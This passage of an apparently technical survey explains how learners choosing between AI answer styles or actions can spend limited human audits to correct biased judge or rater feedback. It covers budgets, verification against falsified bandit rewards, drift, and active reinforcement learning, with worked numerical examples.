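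The underlying statistics are much older. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces the inverse-probability weights to Horvitz and Thompson (1952) and the use of predictions alongside those weights to Cassel and colleagues (1976). The paper also extends the method to quantities that compare several data points at once.

To choose between actions, the learner makes one such estimate for each. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) writes an option's true value as its average judge score plus the judge's average error on it. In world 2, that is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for style A and 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 for style B, so the corrected values rank the styles correctly. The learner needs to audit both styles, because auditing A alone would leave B's value unknown.

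Several recent methods address practical problems with the same estimator. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) pools information about bias across many related tasks, which helps when each task has only a few audits. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives intervals that remain valid even if the analyst watches the results and decides when to stop. In its simulation, three language-model judges score 10,000 items, with a target of 2,000 human audits, and the judges share some of their noise. Shared errors would mislead a method that relies on agreement between judges, but this method uses the human audits to correct for them.

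### Spending audits where they tell most

The audit probability can vary from one answer to the next, as long as it stays positive and each audited error is divided by the probability of auditing that answer. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use a higher probability where the prediction is likely to be wrong. For a fixed number of audits, the variance is lowest when the probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. With equal probabilities, their estimator reduces to the prediction-powered one. In experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, their method needed fewer labels than classical methods, with a reduction of more than 80% in the best case.

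For example, suppose the raters in the good feedback above, who are wrong on 5% of answers overall, are wrong on 1% of easy questions and 21% of hard ones. If 80% of questions are easy, the best split of the same 5% audit rate is to audit about 2.9% of easy answers and 13.3% of hard ones. This reduces the variance from 1.20 to 0.79.

The gain depends on knowing which questions are hard. If the designer swaps the two groups by mistake and audits easy answers 4.6 times as often as hard ones, the variance rises to about 3.6. The estimate is still unbiased, but a few rarely audited errors get very large weights. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) studies this problem and notes that uncertainty scores can be wrong when the test data differs from the training data. For example, a model may be sure of a fluent wrong answer.

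A learner choosing actions has another reason to prefer some audits, which is that they help more in comparing policies. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) makes this comparison with the audit-corrected estimate. If every policy still under consideration would choose the same action in a round, auditing that round cannot help separate them. Their method therefore weighs an audit by how much the round matters to the comparison and by how uncertain the truth remains after the feedback arrives. In their simulations, dropping either factor increased regret. The audit probability must be positive wherever the policies disagree, which is the coverage condition again.

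They also show why it helps to see the feedback before deciding whether to audit. In their example, the feedback is a yes-or-no signal that is "yes" with probability q, whichever action the learner takes. Both actions earn ½ after a "no", but after a "yes" the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Audits are therefore worth making only after a "yes", even though the signal gives no information about which action is better.

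Let q = 1% and T = 10,000, with a budget of ten audits. A learner that must choose whether to audit before seeing the signal will probably waste all ten on rounds without a "yes", and its worst-case regret is at least 45 by Lee and Kosorok's lower bound. A learner that can wait for the first "yes" needs only one audit. It waits 100 rounds on average and loses 0.01 for each wrong action, so its expected regret is at most 1.

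### When the learner does not know which checks are informative

In that example, the learner knows that only "yes" rounds are informative. *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback* (Wu, 2026) examines how many audits the learner needs when it must also discover which rounds are informative. The actions are configurations of an AI system, such as different prompts or document-retrieval methods. The learner picks a configuration, sees an easily obtained diagnostic, such as the category of the user's request, and then decides whether to request a trusted check.

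In Wu's model, audits can distinguish the configurations only in some categories, called the *reliable set*. In these categories, an answer is correct with probability ½ + u(a), where u(a) depends on the configuration a. In every other category, the probability is ½ for all configurations. The learner has finite lists of candidate reliable sets and candidate functions u. It also knows how common each category is, and each candidate set accounts for the same share ρ of requests.

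Any candidate set could be the real one, so audits have to cover all of them. The *fractional hitting number* τ\* measures how hard this is. It is the smallest possible total weight when each category s has a weight x(s) of at least 0 and the weights in every candidate set add up to at least 1. Dividing the weights that achieve this minimum by τ\* gives each category's share of the audits, and every candidate set then receives at least 1/τ\* of them.

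Ten disjoint candidate sets each need their own weight of 1, so τ\* = 10 and the best guarantee for each set is a tenth of the audits. If all ten sets share one category, a weight of 1 on that category covers them all, so τ\* = 1.

Wu's basic algorithm has three steps:

1. Before seeing any results, fix what share of audits should go to each category and each configuration.
2. In each round, pick a configuration at random from the plan, observe the category, and audit with a probability that makes the completed audits match the plan.
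3. After N audits, find the environment that best explains the results, and use its best configuration from then on.

The guarantee comes from comparing two environments with different best configurations. Audits in categories that belong to both reliable sets show the difference between the two functions u. Audits in a category that belongs to only one set separate a real effect from a coin toss. The true reliable set receives at least 1/τ\* of the audits, so the average squared difference in the audits' success rates is at least V/τ\*. Here V is the smallest such squared difference within a reliable set, after spreading the audits over configurations in the best way. The chance of choosing a wrong configuration falls exponentially in N · V/τ\*. It is negligible over T rounds once

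N ≥ 2 · (τ\*/V) · ln(2HZT),

where H is the number of candidate sets and Z the number of candidate functions.

Suppose there are two styles and the reliable set contains 10% of requests. Within it, one style is correct 70% of the time and the other 30%, but the learner doesn't know which is which. Over all requests, the better style is correct 52% of the time and the other 48%. Here u is plus or minus 0.2, V = 0.04 and Z = 2. In the first case, the ten candidate sets are ten separate categories with 10% of requests each. In the second, each set contains its own category with 9% of requests plus a shared category with 1%. For a million rounds, the formula gives:

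| | Ten disjoint sets | Ten sets that share a category |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting number τ\* | 10 | 1 |
| Audits that suffice | 8,753 | 876 |
| Average rounds to collect them | 8,753 | 87,600 |
| Correct answers lost meanwhile | about 175 | about 1,750 |

Sharing a category reduces the number of audits by a factor of ten, but requests in that category arrive only about once every 100 rounds. Until the learner has finished its audits, it uses the two styles equally often and loses 0.02 correct answers per round. It would finish sooner if it audited every round, but it would then need the same 8,753 audits as in the disjoint case. That would be worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than about five times as bad as an audit.

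Wu also proves a converse, which covers learners that adapt both their configurations and their audits to earlier results. The true reliable set can be drawn at random so that each category belongs to it with probability at most 1/τ\*, so few audits are likely to be informative, however the learner chooses them. For the two styles with ten disjoint sets, 11 or fewer audits leave a worst-case regret of at least 10,000 correct answers in a million rounds, out of a possible 40,000. With so few audits, this minimum regret grows in proportion to T.

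The lower bound of 11 audits is far below the upper bound of 8,753. Both scale the same way with τ\* and the size of the effect, but they differ in constant factors and a logarithm. The upper bound also requires the chance of error to be below one in two million. Allowing a 1% chance of error lowers it to about 3,800. A learner that already knew the reliable category would need at most 58 audits there.

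The number of audits needed scales differently when categories rarely repeat. Wu compares two kinds of uncertainty for systems with d separate features, only one of which affects quality. In the *structured* case, the list of candidate sets is manageable, and the number of audits grows like d · τ\*/u², where u is now the size of the effect. In the *diffuse* case, any set of a given size drawn from a huge number of categories could be the reliable one, and the number grows like d · (τ\*)²/u².

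With τ\* = 10, about one audit in ten falls in the reliable set in the structured case, and the learner can recognise the category when it comes up again. In the diffuse case, almost every request has a new label, so the learner cannot tell from past audits whether the current request is informative. It can only average over all requests, which shrinks an effect of 20 percentage points to 2 and makes each audit a hundredth as informative. For 32 features and u = 0.2, the scale is 8,000 audits in the structured case and 80,000 in the diffuse case, before constants and logarithms. Wu proves that no way of selecting audits improves the diffuse rate.

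Wu's simulations support the idea when the model is right. In 36 settings of 8,192 rounds each, he tested a version of Thompson sampling that tracks which categories may be informative. In 22 settings, its regret was clearly lower than that of a version that ignored categories, and the comparison was inconclusive in the other 14. On average, its regret was 34% to 56% of the other version's, depending on the audit budget. But the theorem does not cover this learner. It covers a fixed plan that had more than twice the regret, 196 against 84, although the plan's final choices were usually good. When 75% of requests were uninformative, only about half of the runs used all of the largest audit budget before time ran out.

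The category-aware learner loses its advantage if the model is wrong. In a separate test, Wu let some of the effect appear outside the supposed reliable set without changing the true rewards, and the learner's lead disappeared. When he also changed the true rewards by up to 5 or 10 percentage points, the category-aware learner's regret was 1.4 and 1.8 times that of the simpler learner, respectively.

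Tests on real AI evaluations were less encouraging. On JudgeBench, a benchmark for language-model judges, Wu first had to estimate the candidate sets and effects from 144 trusted labels. The resulting plans had 12 and 16 times the regret of Thompson sampling with uniformly spread audits. In the same replay, choosing the configuration that looked best on the 144 labels had zero regret. In a study of 32 judges, selecting audits by category changed how long the audits took but did not reduce regret. A later version with a more complete list of reliable sets did better in some settings, but Wu designed it after seeing the first failure and does not count it as confirmation. He concludes that the evidence supports the mechanism when the model is exact, but that practical gains depend on how well the model is estimated and how long the audits take.

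## How the number of audits trades against regret

Once audits cover the answers that matter, the designer still has to decide how many to run. To isolate the effect of audits, assume that approvals carry no usable information. Raters approve 70% of A's answers and 60% of B's in both worlds, and knowing whether they approved an audited answer adds nothing to the auditor's verdict. The learner then finds out about correctness only from its N audits.

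### A large gap needs few audits

An unaudited round adds nothing to the KL divergence between the worlds. If world 1 is true, an audit of style A adds 0.37 and an audit of style B adds 0.51, so N audits add at most 0.51N. (In world 2 the two numbers change places.) The Bretagnolle–Huber bound becomes

max(R₁, R₂) ≥ (ΔT/8) · exp(−0.51N).

With Δ = 0.4 and T = 1,000,000, ΔT/8 is 50,000. The bound reaches 100 when exp(−0.51N) falls to 1/500, which takes slightly more than 12 audits. A learner with 12 audits or fewer therefore can't guarantee regret of 100 or less. In general, regret of order log T requires exp(−0.51N) to be about (log T)/T or smaller, so N has to grow like log T. Lowering the bound from 100 to 1 takes only about nine more audits.

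The simple test described earlier audits N answers in style A and stays with A if more than 70% are correct. It needs about a hundred audits. By Hoeffding's inequality, the test chooses the wrong style with probability at most exp(−0.08N), and a wrong choice loses up to 400,000 correct answers. In world 2, each round of the test also loses 0.4 correct answers on average. With 112 audits, the total expected loss is below 100 correct answers in either world.

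Much of the difference between 13 and 112 comes from the crude inequality and the fixed length of the test. With exact binomial probabilities, 55 audits are enough if the learner stays with A when at most 14 answers are wrong. Stopping early reduces the average number further. A learner that starts from even odds and stops when the odds reach 5,000 to 1 for either world uses on average at most 25 audits in world 1 and at most 20 in world 2, and its regret stays below 90.

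Smaller gaps between success rates require many more audits, because the divergence per audit shrinks roughly as the square of the gap. Wu proves a bound of the same form for two configurations that are correct with probability ½ + x and ½ − x. With N audits, worst-case regret is at least (xT/2) · exp(−κN), where κ is at most 16x². If the success rates are 52% and 48%, κ is about 0.0032, and keeping regret down to 100 over a million rounds takes more than 1,400 audits. This gap is a tenth of the gap between the two styles, and the bound on the number of audits is about a hundred times as large.

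### When the gap can be arbitrarily small

A designer usually doesn't know the gap in advance. Suppose one style is correct with probability ½ + Δ/2 and the other with probability ½ − Δ/2, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Each audit adds about 2Δ² to the divergence, so the bound is roughly

max(R₁, R₂) ≥ (ΔT/8) · exp(−2NΔ²).

Gaps of intermediate size cause the most regret, as in an ordinary bandit. The bound is highest at Δ = 1/(2√N), where it equals about 0.04 · T/√N. This worst gap is 5 percentage points with 100 audits and half a point with 10,000.

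A simple learner matches this up to a constant. It audits each style N/2 times and then uses the one with more correct answers. The measured difference between the styles has a standard error of about 1/√N. Regret is largest when the true gap is about three quarters of that standard error. At that gap, the learner picks the wrong style 23% of the time, and its regret is about 0.17 · T/√N.

With K actions, each receives only N/K audits. The standard errors are then of order √(K/N), and the worst-case regret is of order

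T · √(K/N).

*Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2021) proves that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Worst-case regret is at least T√(K/N)/140, or T/140 if there are fewer audits than actions. This bound applies even to learners that stay within N audits only on average, so occasionally exceeding the limit doesn't help in the worst case.

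Halving the regret takes four times as many audits. When the learner audits every round (N = T), the formula gives the √(KT) regret of an ordinary bandit. Efroni and colleagues show that when some actions cost more to audit than others, total spending replaces N and the sum of the actions' audit costs replaces K, up to a logarithmic factor. The formula therefore gives the same regret whether auditing the two styles costs 1 and 3 or 2 each.

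Informative approvals would make each audit more useful. With good feedback, the audit-corrected estimate made 500 audits equivalent to about 2,080, which would roughly halve T/√N.

### Choosing the budget

If an audit costs c, measured in wrong answers, the designer wants to minimise

T/√N + cN.

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives −T/(2N^(3/2)) + c = 0, so the best budget is

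N = (T/2c)^(2/3),

and the total cost is about 1.9 · c^(1/3) · T^(2/3). For T = 1,000,000:

| Price c | Audits N | Regret T/√N | Spent on audits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29,200 | 5,800 | 2,900 | 8,800 |
| 1 | 6,300 | 12,600 | 6,300 | 18,900 |
| 10 | 1,360 | 27,100 | 13,600 | 40,700 |
| 100 | 290 | 58,500 | 29,200 | 87,700 |

At the optimum, regret is always twice the spending on audits. If the price of an audit rises eightfold, the best number of audits falls to a quarter and the total cost doubles. The best audit rate also falls as the run gets longer. At c = 1, it is 0.63% for a million rounds and 0.063% for a billion.

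The designer doesn't need to hit the optimal number of audits exactly. At c = 1, running half that number raises the total by 11%, and running twice that number raises it by 14%.

The calculation sets the constant in front of T/√N to 1. If the constant is instead 0.17, as for the simple two-style learner, the best number of audits at c = 1 falls from about 6,300 to about 1,900. Knowing the gap makes a bigger difference. If the designer is sure that worlds 1 and 2 are the only candidates, the quantity to minimise is 400,000 · exp(−0.08N) + N. The best N is then about 130, and the total stays below 200 even when it includes the wrong answers given during the test.

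Efroni and colleagues object to counting each audit as lost reward and prefer a hard limit on the number of audits. In a recommendation system, for example, users get annoyed when asked for ratings, and nobody knows how to convert that annoyance into lost reward. Expert time is easier to convert, but the designer still has to decide how many hours of it one avoided mistake is worth.

### Audits against falsified feedback

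*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies a worse case than uninformative raters, in which an attacker falsifies feedback on purpose. The attacker sees the learner's action and its true reward, and can change the reward to any value between 0 and 1 before the learner sees it. The *contamination* C is the total size of these changes. The learner can use an audit, which the paper calls verification, to reveal the true reward of the action it took in a round.

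An attacker can mislead standard bandit algorithms by falsifying very few rewards. The attacker picks a bad action to promote and reports a reward of 0 whenever the learner tries anything else. An efficient learner gives up on an action that looks bad after about log T tries, so the attacker has to falsify only about that many rewards. In world 2, getting the learner to use style A takes on the order of ln(T)/0.5² false rewards, or about 55 in a million rounds, ignoring constant factors. The learner then gives nearly 400,000 fewer correct answers.

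Rangi and colleagues also show that this number is necessary against at least one standard algorithm, the optimistic method *UCB*. For large enough t, UCB tries every action at least ln(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it sees, so an attacker whose contamination grows more slowly than log T cannot outweigh the true rewards from those tries.

Verifying enough rounds repairs the damage the attacker does. In every unverified round the attacker can report 0, which makes that feedback as uninformative as the approvals in the earlier calculation, so the same reasoning applies. Rangi and colleagues prove that if the number of verifications is at most of order (log T)^(1−α) for some α above 0, regret exceeds order log T. They also give two algorithms that keep regret to order log T using order log T verifications.

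*Secure-ETC* explores first, verifying every round until it has found the best action with confidence 1 − 1/T. It then commits to that action and ignores all further feedback. Committing to the wrong action adds at most T to the regret and has probability 1/T, so it adds at most 1 to the expected regret. The length of the exploration has to depend on the data, because any fixed number of rounds would be too few for some gaps. The number of verifications is of order log T/Δ² for each worse action, and the regret is of order log T/Δ. In the two-style example, ln T/Δ² is about 86. With small probability, however, the algorithm may keep exploring until the end.

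*Secure-UCB* mixes exploration with ordinary use:

1. For each action, take the average of its verified rewards and add a bonus of √(400 ln T/n), where n is the number of times the learner has verified that action. Use the action with the highest total.
2. Verify the reward if n is at most 1,200 · ln T/g², where g is a cautious estimate of the gap between the best action and the runner-up.
3. Otherwise, ignore the reward.

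This algorithm has the same order of regret and verifications as Secure-ETC, but its constants are very large. In the two-style example, g almost never exceeds 0.4, so the algorithm verifies its preferred style more than 100,000 times before it stops. The early-stopping test needed 25 audits, but its task was easier because it assumed that only two worlds were possible.

Both algorithms learn nothing from unverified feedback, so no amount of contamination can affect them, but they also don't benefit when that feedback is uncontaminated.

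Rangi and colleagues then allow at most N verifications and put no limit on the attacker's contamination. In their construction, one randomly chosen action is better than the rest by √(K/N)/4, and every unverified reward is a fair coin toss. Any learner then has regret at least of order T√(K/N). Regret plus the number of verifications is at least of order T^(2/3), which is also the rate for hard partial-monitoring games.

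If contamination is limited too, unverified rewards become useful again. *Secure-BARBAR* verifies the first N/K tries of each action and keeps the average. In later epochs it estimates each action's reward from unverified feedback, but it limits how far false rewards can move the estimate from the verified average. The limit is the statistical error of that average plus a sixteenth of the action's latest estimated gap.

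The resulting regret is of order min(C, T/√N), ignoring factors for K and logarithms and the usual regret of a bandit without an attacker. No learner can guarantee less than order C without verification. With a million rounds and 10,000 verifications, T/√N is 10,000, so an attacker with a contamination budget of 300,000 does no more harm under this bound than one with 10,000. If C is only 5,000, the verifications don't improve the bound. (The proof also includes a term of up to N for the verification rounds, which the stated bound leaves out. It matters when N is larger than min(C, T/√N).)

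The guarantee covers *weak* attackers, who must choose the contamination before they see the learner's action. Raters with fixed habits seem to qualify, because the way they misjudge each style doesn't depend on when the learner uses it. But their contamination grows in proportion to T, so their bound is T/√N. Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar result for attackers who see the action first, but the learner has to know C in advance.

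### Why log T audits are enough and also too few

Rangi and colleagues state that about log T verifications restore the best possible regret, and also that full recovery is impossible if the number of verifications is of smaller order than T. These results are consistent because they treat the gap differently. In the first, the gap is fixed while T grows, and the learner may use as many verifications as it needs, which is of order log T/Δ². In the second, N and T are fixed, and the gap is then chosen to be the worst case for that N.

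For T = 1,000,000 and two styles that are both correct about half the time, the numbers look like this:

| Gap Δ | ln T/Δ² | Regret after 1,000 audits, 500 per style |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 86 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 1,400 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 5,500 | 2,850 |
| 0.025 | 22,000 | 5,400 |
| 0.01 | 138,000 | 3,800 |
| 0.001 | 13.8 million | 490 |

The middle column gives the order of the number of audits an algorithm such as Secure-ETC would use. At a gap of 0.001, that number exceeds the number of rounds, so the learner would never finish exploring. The last column shows that the learner wouldn't lose much by guessing at that gap. A budget of 1,000 audits does the most damage at gaps of two or three percentage points.

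"Full recovery" in the second result means regret of order √(KT), whatever the gap. The worst-case regret, T√(K/N), falls to that order only when N is of order T. At an audit rate of 1%, it is ten times √(KT). Rangi and colleagues leave open how regret depends on the gap when verifications are capped.

A designer can avoid the problem by deciding which gaps are too small to care about. Ignoring every gap below 0.05 loses at most 0.05 correct answers per round, and the number of audits is then of order log T again.

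### Audits that grade every action at once

So far, an audit has revealed the true reward of one answer. If the auditor instead writes down the correct answer, the designer can use it to score the answers that all K styles would have given. *Label-efficient prediction*, a problem that Helmbold and Panizza proposed, works this way. A forecaster guesses each item in a sequence and can choose to see the true item only occasionally. The sequence can be arbitrary, so it does not have to follow a fixed distribution. Regret compares the forecaster with the best single choice in hindsight.

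Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, found matching upper and lower bounds on regret for a fixed number of queries. The regret is of order T√(ln K/N), so it grows much more slowly with the number of actions than in a bandit. With 100 styles, 10,000 audits and a million rounds, T√(ln K/N) is about 21,000, compared with 100,000 for T√(K/N), the rate when each audit checks only one answer. Matching the lower figure with single-answer checks would take about 22 times as many audits. Even if an expert takes twice as long to write out the correct answer as to check one answer, writing out correct answers would still take far less expert time in total.

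Some sequences are easier than the worst case. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) gives lower bounds on regret in terms of how much the losses vary over time, both for audits that reveal all losses and for audits that reveal one. These bounds scale with the square root of the variation, so they are a tenth as high when the variation is 1% of its maximum. The best possible regret in such cases is still unknown.

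Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also asked how slowly the number of queries can grow while average regret still vanishes. Growth slightly faster than log T is enough. The conference version of the paper (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004) gives the number as (ln T)(ln ln T)², which is about 95 queries in a million rounds. Any N that grows without limit makes T√(ln K/N) a vanishing share of T, but the logarithmic rate gives a stronger guarantee, *Hannan consistency*, under which average regret vanishes in almost every run and not just on average over runs. The guarantee describes the limit and is weak at realistic lengths. With 95 queries and two actions, √(ln K/N) is still more than 8% per round.

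An even stronger kind of query reveals the best action for the current round before the learner acts. For example, an expert might answer the question before the assistant replies. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) gives an algorithm with regret of order T² · ln K/N² when the learner gets feedback only in the N rounds when it queries. With two actions, a million rounds and 10,000 queries, that is about 6,900, similar to the 8,300 from T√(ln K/N). With 100,000 queries it is about 70, compared with 2,600. The improvement is possible because the learner can do better than any fixed action in the rounds when it queries, which offsets losses in other rounds.

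### When to spend the audits

The next table gives the regret for four audit schedules with two styles, ignoring constants. In the worst-case columns, each audit checks one answer.

| Audits in T rounds | N at T = 1,000,000 | Worst-case regret | At T = 1,000,000 | Regret for a fixed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log T | 14 | T/√(log T) | 269,000 | log T, if N is a large enough multiple of log T |
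| √T | 1,000 | T^(3/4) | 31,600 | log T |
| T^(2/3) | 10,000 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | log T |
| 10% of rounds | 100,000 | √T | 3,160 | log T |

The "large enough multiple" is of order 1/Δ², so the first row guarantees little when gaps are small. The last column also applies to long runs, where a budget of √T exceeds log T/Δ².

These figures assume that all audits are available from the start. Efroni and colleagues let the budget arrive over time, and find that the regret is then of order Σ √(K/B(t)), where B(t) is the number of audits released by round t. If B(t) grows like √t, t^(2/3) or a fixed share of t, the sum is 4/3, 3/2 or 2 times as high, respectively, as when the same total is available from the start. Releasing ten audits every 1,000 rounds gives the same order of regret as a steady rate of 1%. But if the whole budget arrives at the end, regret is linear, because the learner has used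 up its rounds before it can audit any of them. For bandits, knowing the future budget does not improve the worst-case order of regret.

When nothing changes over time and all questions are alike, the learner can do all its audits at the beginning. Efroni and colleagues prove that for any learner that uses at most N audits, there is another that makes all its audits in the first N rounds and has exactly the same expected regret. An unaudited round provides no information, so moving the audited rounds earlier changes the order of the losses but not their expected total.

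Spreading audits at random over the run is worse in this setting than collecting them all at the start, because the learner makes more choices before it has the evidence. At an audit rate of 1%, the 112 audits of the simple test take about 11,200 rounds to collect. If the learner chooses between the styles by coin toss in the meantime, it loses about 2,240 correct answers. If it collects all 112 audits at the start, it loses at most 45.

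Front-loading audits is dangerous when there are different kinds of question. Efroni and colleagues construct an example with two kinds of question and two actions. The budget grows by one audit in about half of the rounds, and an adversary sends the first kind of question whenever an audit has just become available and the second kind otherwise. A greedy learner, which audits whenever it can, uses all its audits on the first kind, so it never learns which action suits the second, and its regret is at least T/4. A company that audits only during office hours could make the same mistake without any adversary if different kinds of question arrive at night.

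Their remedy, *confidence-budget matching*, is to audit only when the learner is still uncertain about the action it has chosen. The learner audits if the action's confidence interval is wider than a threshold proportional to 1/√B(t). In a plain bandit with K actions, this means auditing an action if it has been audited fewer than about B(t)/K times. Each action has its own share of the budget, so no action can use up the audits that another will need. With 1,000 audits and two styles, each style gets up to 500.

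For bandits, the regret is of order √(KT) + Σ √(K/B(t)), up to logarithmic factors, even if an adversary controls how the budget arrives. In the example with two kinds of question, the version for contextual problems reduces regret from linear to order √T. The rule's worst-case regret is no worse in order than that of greedy auditing, so it is the safer default.

Choosing audits adaptively can help a little beyond this. Wu compared a fixed audit plan with an adaptive one in 24 simulated settings. The adaptive plan aimed 75% of its sampling at environments not yet distinguished from its current best guess, and took the other 25% from the fixed plan as a safeguard. Its regret was about 7% lower overall, with a clear reduction in nine settings and inconclusive results in the other 15. In a follow-up on new random draws, it took about 2.6 times as long to use up its audits. Removing the safeguard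 made little difference to regret, and the safeguard's error guarantee was too loose to be informative in any setting.

### Why auditing cannot stop if things drift

Secure-ETC permanently stops auditing once it is confident, which is safe only if the truth doesn't change. Suppose the learner makes its last audit in round 1,000 and correctly decides that style A is better. A may stay better, or users' questions may change so that A is correct 50% of the time and B 90%, while approval rates stay at 70% and 60%. The learner's record is the same in both futures, so the two-world argument applies from round 1,001 on. Regret, measured against the better style at the time, is then at least Δ/2 per round in one of the futures, or about 200,000 over a million rounds.

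By the same reasoning, the learner risks losing ΔL/2 in any stretch of L rounds without an audit.

A drifting bias causes the same problem for a learner that relies on corrected approvals. In world 1, audits show that raters undervalue A by 20 points, so the learner adds 20 to A's approval rate and gets the right answer. If approval of A later falls from 70% to 50%, either A has become worse or the raters have become stricter, and the learner can't tell which from approvals alone. The approval rate could even stay at 70% while A's correctness falls from 90% to 40%, below B's 50%, if the raters go from undervaluing A by 20 points to overvaluing it by 30.

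How often to audit depends on how often things change. Suppose a change comes about every L rounds, and the learner needs m audits to notice it. At an audit rate p, noticing takes m/p rounds and loses Δm/p correct answers, while auditing costs cpL between one change and the next. The total is lowest at

p = √(Δm/(cL)).

With Δ = 0.4, m = 25, c = 1 and a change every 100,000 rounds, the best audit rate is 1%. The learner detects each change after about 2,500 rounds, by which time it has lost 1,000 correct answers, and it loses another 1,000 to audits. The total loss is 2% of the rounds, however long the run is. If changes become four times as frequent, the best audit rate and the loss per round both double.

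The learner also has to forget old audits. Confidence-budget matching with a steadily growing budget never stops auditing, but it averages all past results for an action. After 1,000 audits at 90%, another 100 at 50% would lower the average only to about 86%, and the learner would keep using style A.

Random timing is useful here, although it was wasteful when nothing changed. A fixed timetable leaves predictable gaps between audits, and changes confined to those gaps go unnoticed, whereas random audits can fall in any round. The audits also have to cover the style the learner isn't using, in case it has improved.

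## Audits when actions change the state

A bandit learner can audit any action in any round, but in a Markov decision process the learner usually has to reach a state before it can audit the reward there. Suppose a corridor has ten rooms, each with one door that leads onward and one that leads back to the start. A learner that picks doors at random gets through all ten rooms on average once in 1,024 attempts, so it can rarely audit rewards at the far end until it has learned which doors lead onward.

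When actions change the state, a wrong reward estimate can cause a bad choice many rounds before that reward is due. Suppose a learner chooses between two branches of nine rounds each. The left branch earns 0.5 per round, or 4.5 in total. The right branch earns 0.45 in each of the first eight rounds, and the learner believes that the ninth earns 1, for a total of 4.6. If the ninth reward is really 0, the right branch earns only 3.6, and the learner loses 0.9 each time it takes that branch. Audits of the first eight rounds would not detect the error.

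### A two-world problem in every state

Suppose an assistant handles S = 100 topics in rotation, and a separate coin toss for each topic decides whether its own version of world 1 or world 2 applies. There are 2^100 possible environments, and an audit in one topic gives no information about any other.

The Bretagnolle–Huber bound applies to each topic separately. A topic comes up in T/S rounds, so with n audits it adds at least (ΔT/8S) · exp(−0.51n) to the regret, averaged over its coin toss. The sum over topics is smallest when the learner spreads its N audits evenly, which gives

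average regret ≥ (ΔT/8) · exp(−0.51N/S).

This is the single-state bound with N/S in place of N. Keeping regret down to 100 over a million rounds takes more than 12 audits with one topic and more than 1,200 with 100 topics.

The count includes only states where a wrong choice matters. If a topic comes up ten times in a million rounds, a wrong choice on it can lose the learner at most four correct answers. If an audit counts as much against the learner as one wrong answer, the learner should guess on that topic rather than audit it.

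A state that good policies never visit also needs less auditing. Suppose the assistant can pass a question to an older tool with two settings, which are correct 30% and 25% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, finding the better one takes up to 1,842 audits of each setting, with at most a 1% chance of error. But a learner that already has a style with 90% accuracy only needs to show that neither setting comes close to 90%. For that, 26 audits of a setting are enough to tell 30% from 90% with the same chance of error.

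A learner that knows how its actions change the state can sometimes rule out a state without auditing it. Suppose reaching a state takes nine rounds without reward, and the learner then has to start again. Even if the state gives the maximum reward of 1, this route averages only 0.1 per round, so a learner with an option that averages more does not need to audit the state.

### Choosing which step to audit

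*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that sees a reward only if it queries, and each query has a cost c. In each round the learner chooses an action and decides whether to query, so a query is an audit of the current step. The learner tries to maximise total reward minus total query cost.

The paper points out that some states are unavoidable, such as the starting position in chess. Every policy collects the same reward there, so knowing that reward can't improve any choice. One of its test environments, "long-Y", is a corridor that splits only at the end, so the learner should query only the two end states.

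*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) compares such a corridor, called Late Fork, with Early Fork, where the path splits at the start. In Early Fork, every later reward affects the choice between branches, so the learner should query everywhere.

Early Fork can need many more audits. Suppose each branch has nine independent rewards with the same variance, and the better branch's expected total is higher by a fixed amount. The variance of a branch's total is nine times that of one reward, so the learner needs nine times as many audited trips as it would to compare two single rewards with the same gap. Each trip also takes nine audits, so the learner needs 81 times as many audits overall.

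The value of a query is the extra reward that the learner expects to earn by choosing better afterwards. This is hard to calculate because one more observation rarely changes which action looks best. A learner that considers only the next query will usually find it worthless and stop too soon. Krueger and colleagues therefore propose the *mind-changing cost heuristic* for bandits. It estimates how many queries in a row, m, would bring the runner-up level with the current favourite, and continues only if

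c · m < α · (expected loss from committing now),

where α is a setting. If m is 12, c is 2 and α is 1, the learner continues as long as it expects to lose more than 24 by committing. In simulations with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more reliable across the two costs.

For Markov decision processes, Krueger and colleagues estimate the value of knowing each reward separately. The number of queries for action a in state s is

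N(s, a) = k · E · VOI / c,

where E is the number of episodes left, VOI is the gain per episode from knowing that reward exactly, and k controls how eager the learner is to query. If knowing a reward is worth 0.02 per episode, 4,096 episodes remain and c = 10, then k = 1 gives about eight queries. At k = 1, the learner spends as much on queries as perfect knowledge of the reward would be worth, so a smaller k seems sensible.

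Krueger and colleagues calculate the value of information (VOI) in two ways. The greedy version compares the current learner with one that also knows the reward in question. In Early Fork, it can assign zero to every reward on a branch if learning any single one could not change the learner's choice, even though learning all of them could. The "omniscient" version avoids this problem by assuming that the learner already knows every other reward, but it ignores what the learner must give up to acquire that knowledge. Neither version accounts for the reward lost while travelling to a hard-to-reach state, which they list as a needed extension.

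Another of their methods simulates whole runs to choose one number of queries to use for every state–action pair. Besides long-Y, the test environments were a chain of length 10 with reward only at the end and a 4 × 4 grid with rewards along the diagonal. Learners had 4,096 episodes in each environment, with query costs of 1 and 10.

The learner sees state changes without querying, so it can first learn how actions change the state and then query where it matters. But optimistic methods and Thompson sampling never query, just as they never audit in bandits. Schulze and Evans add that temporal-difference learning, which updates an action's estimated value from experience, learns to avoid queries because each one carries a penalty.

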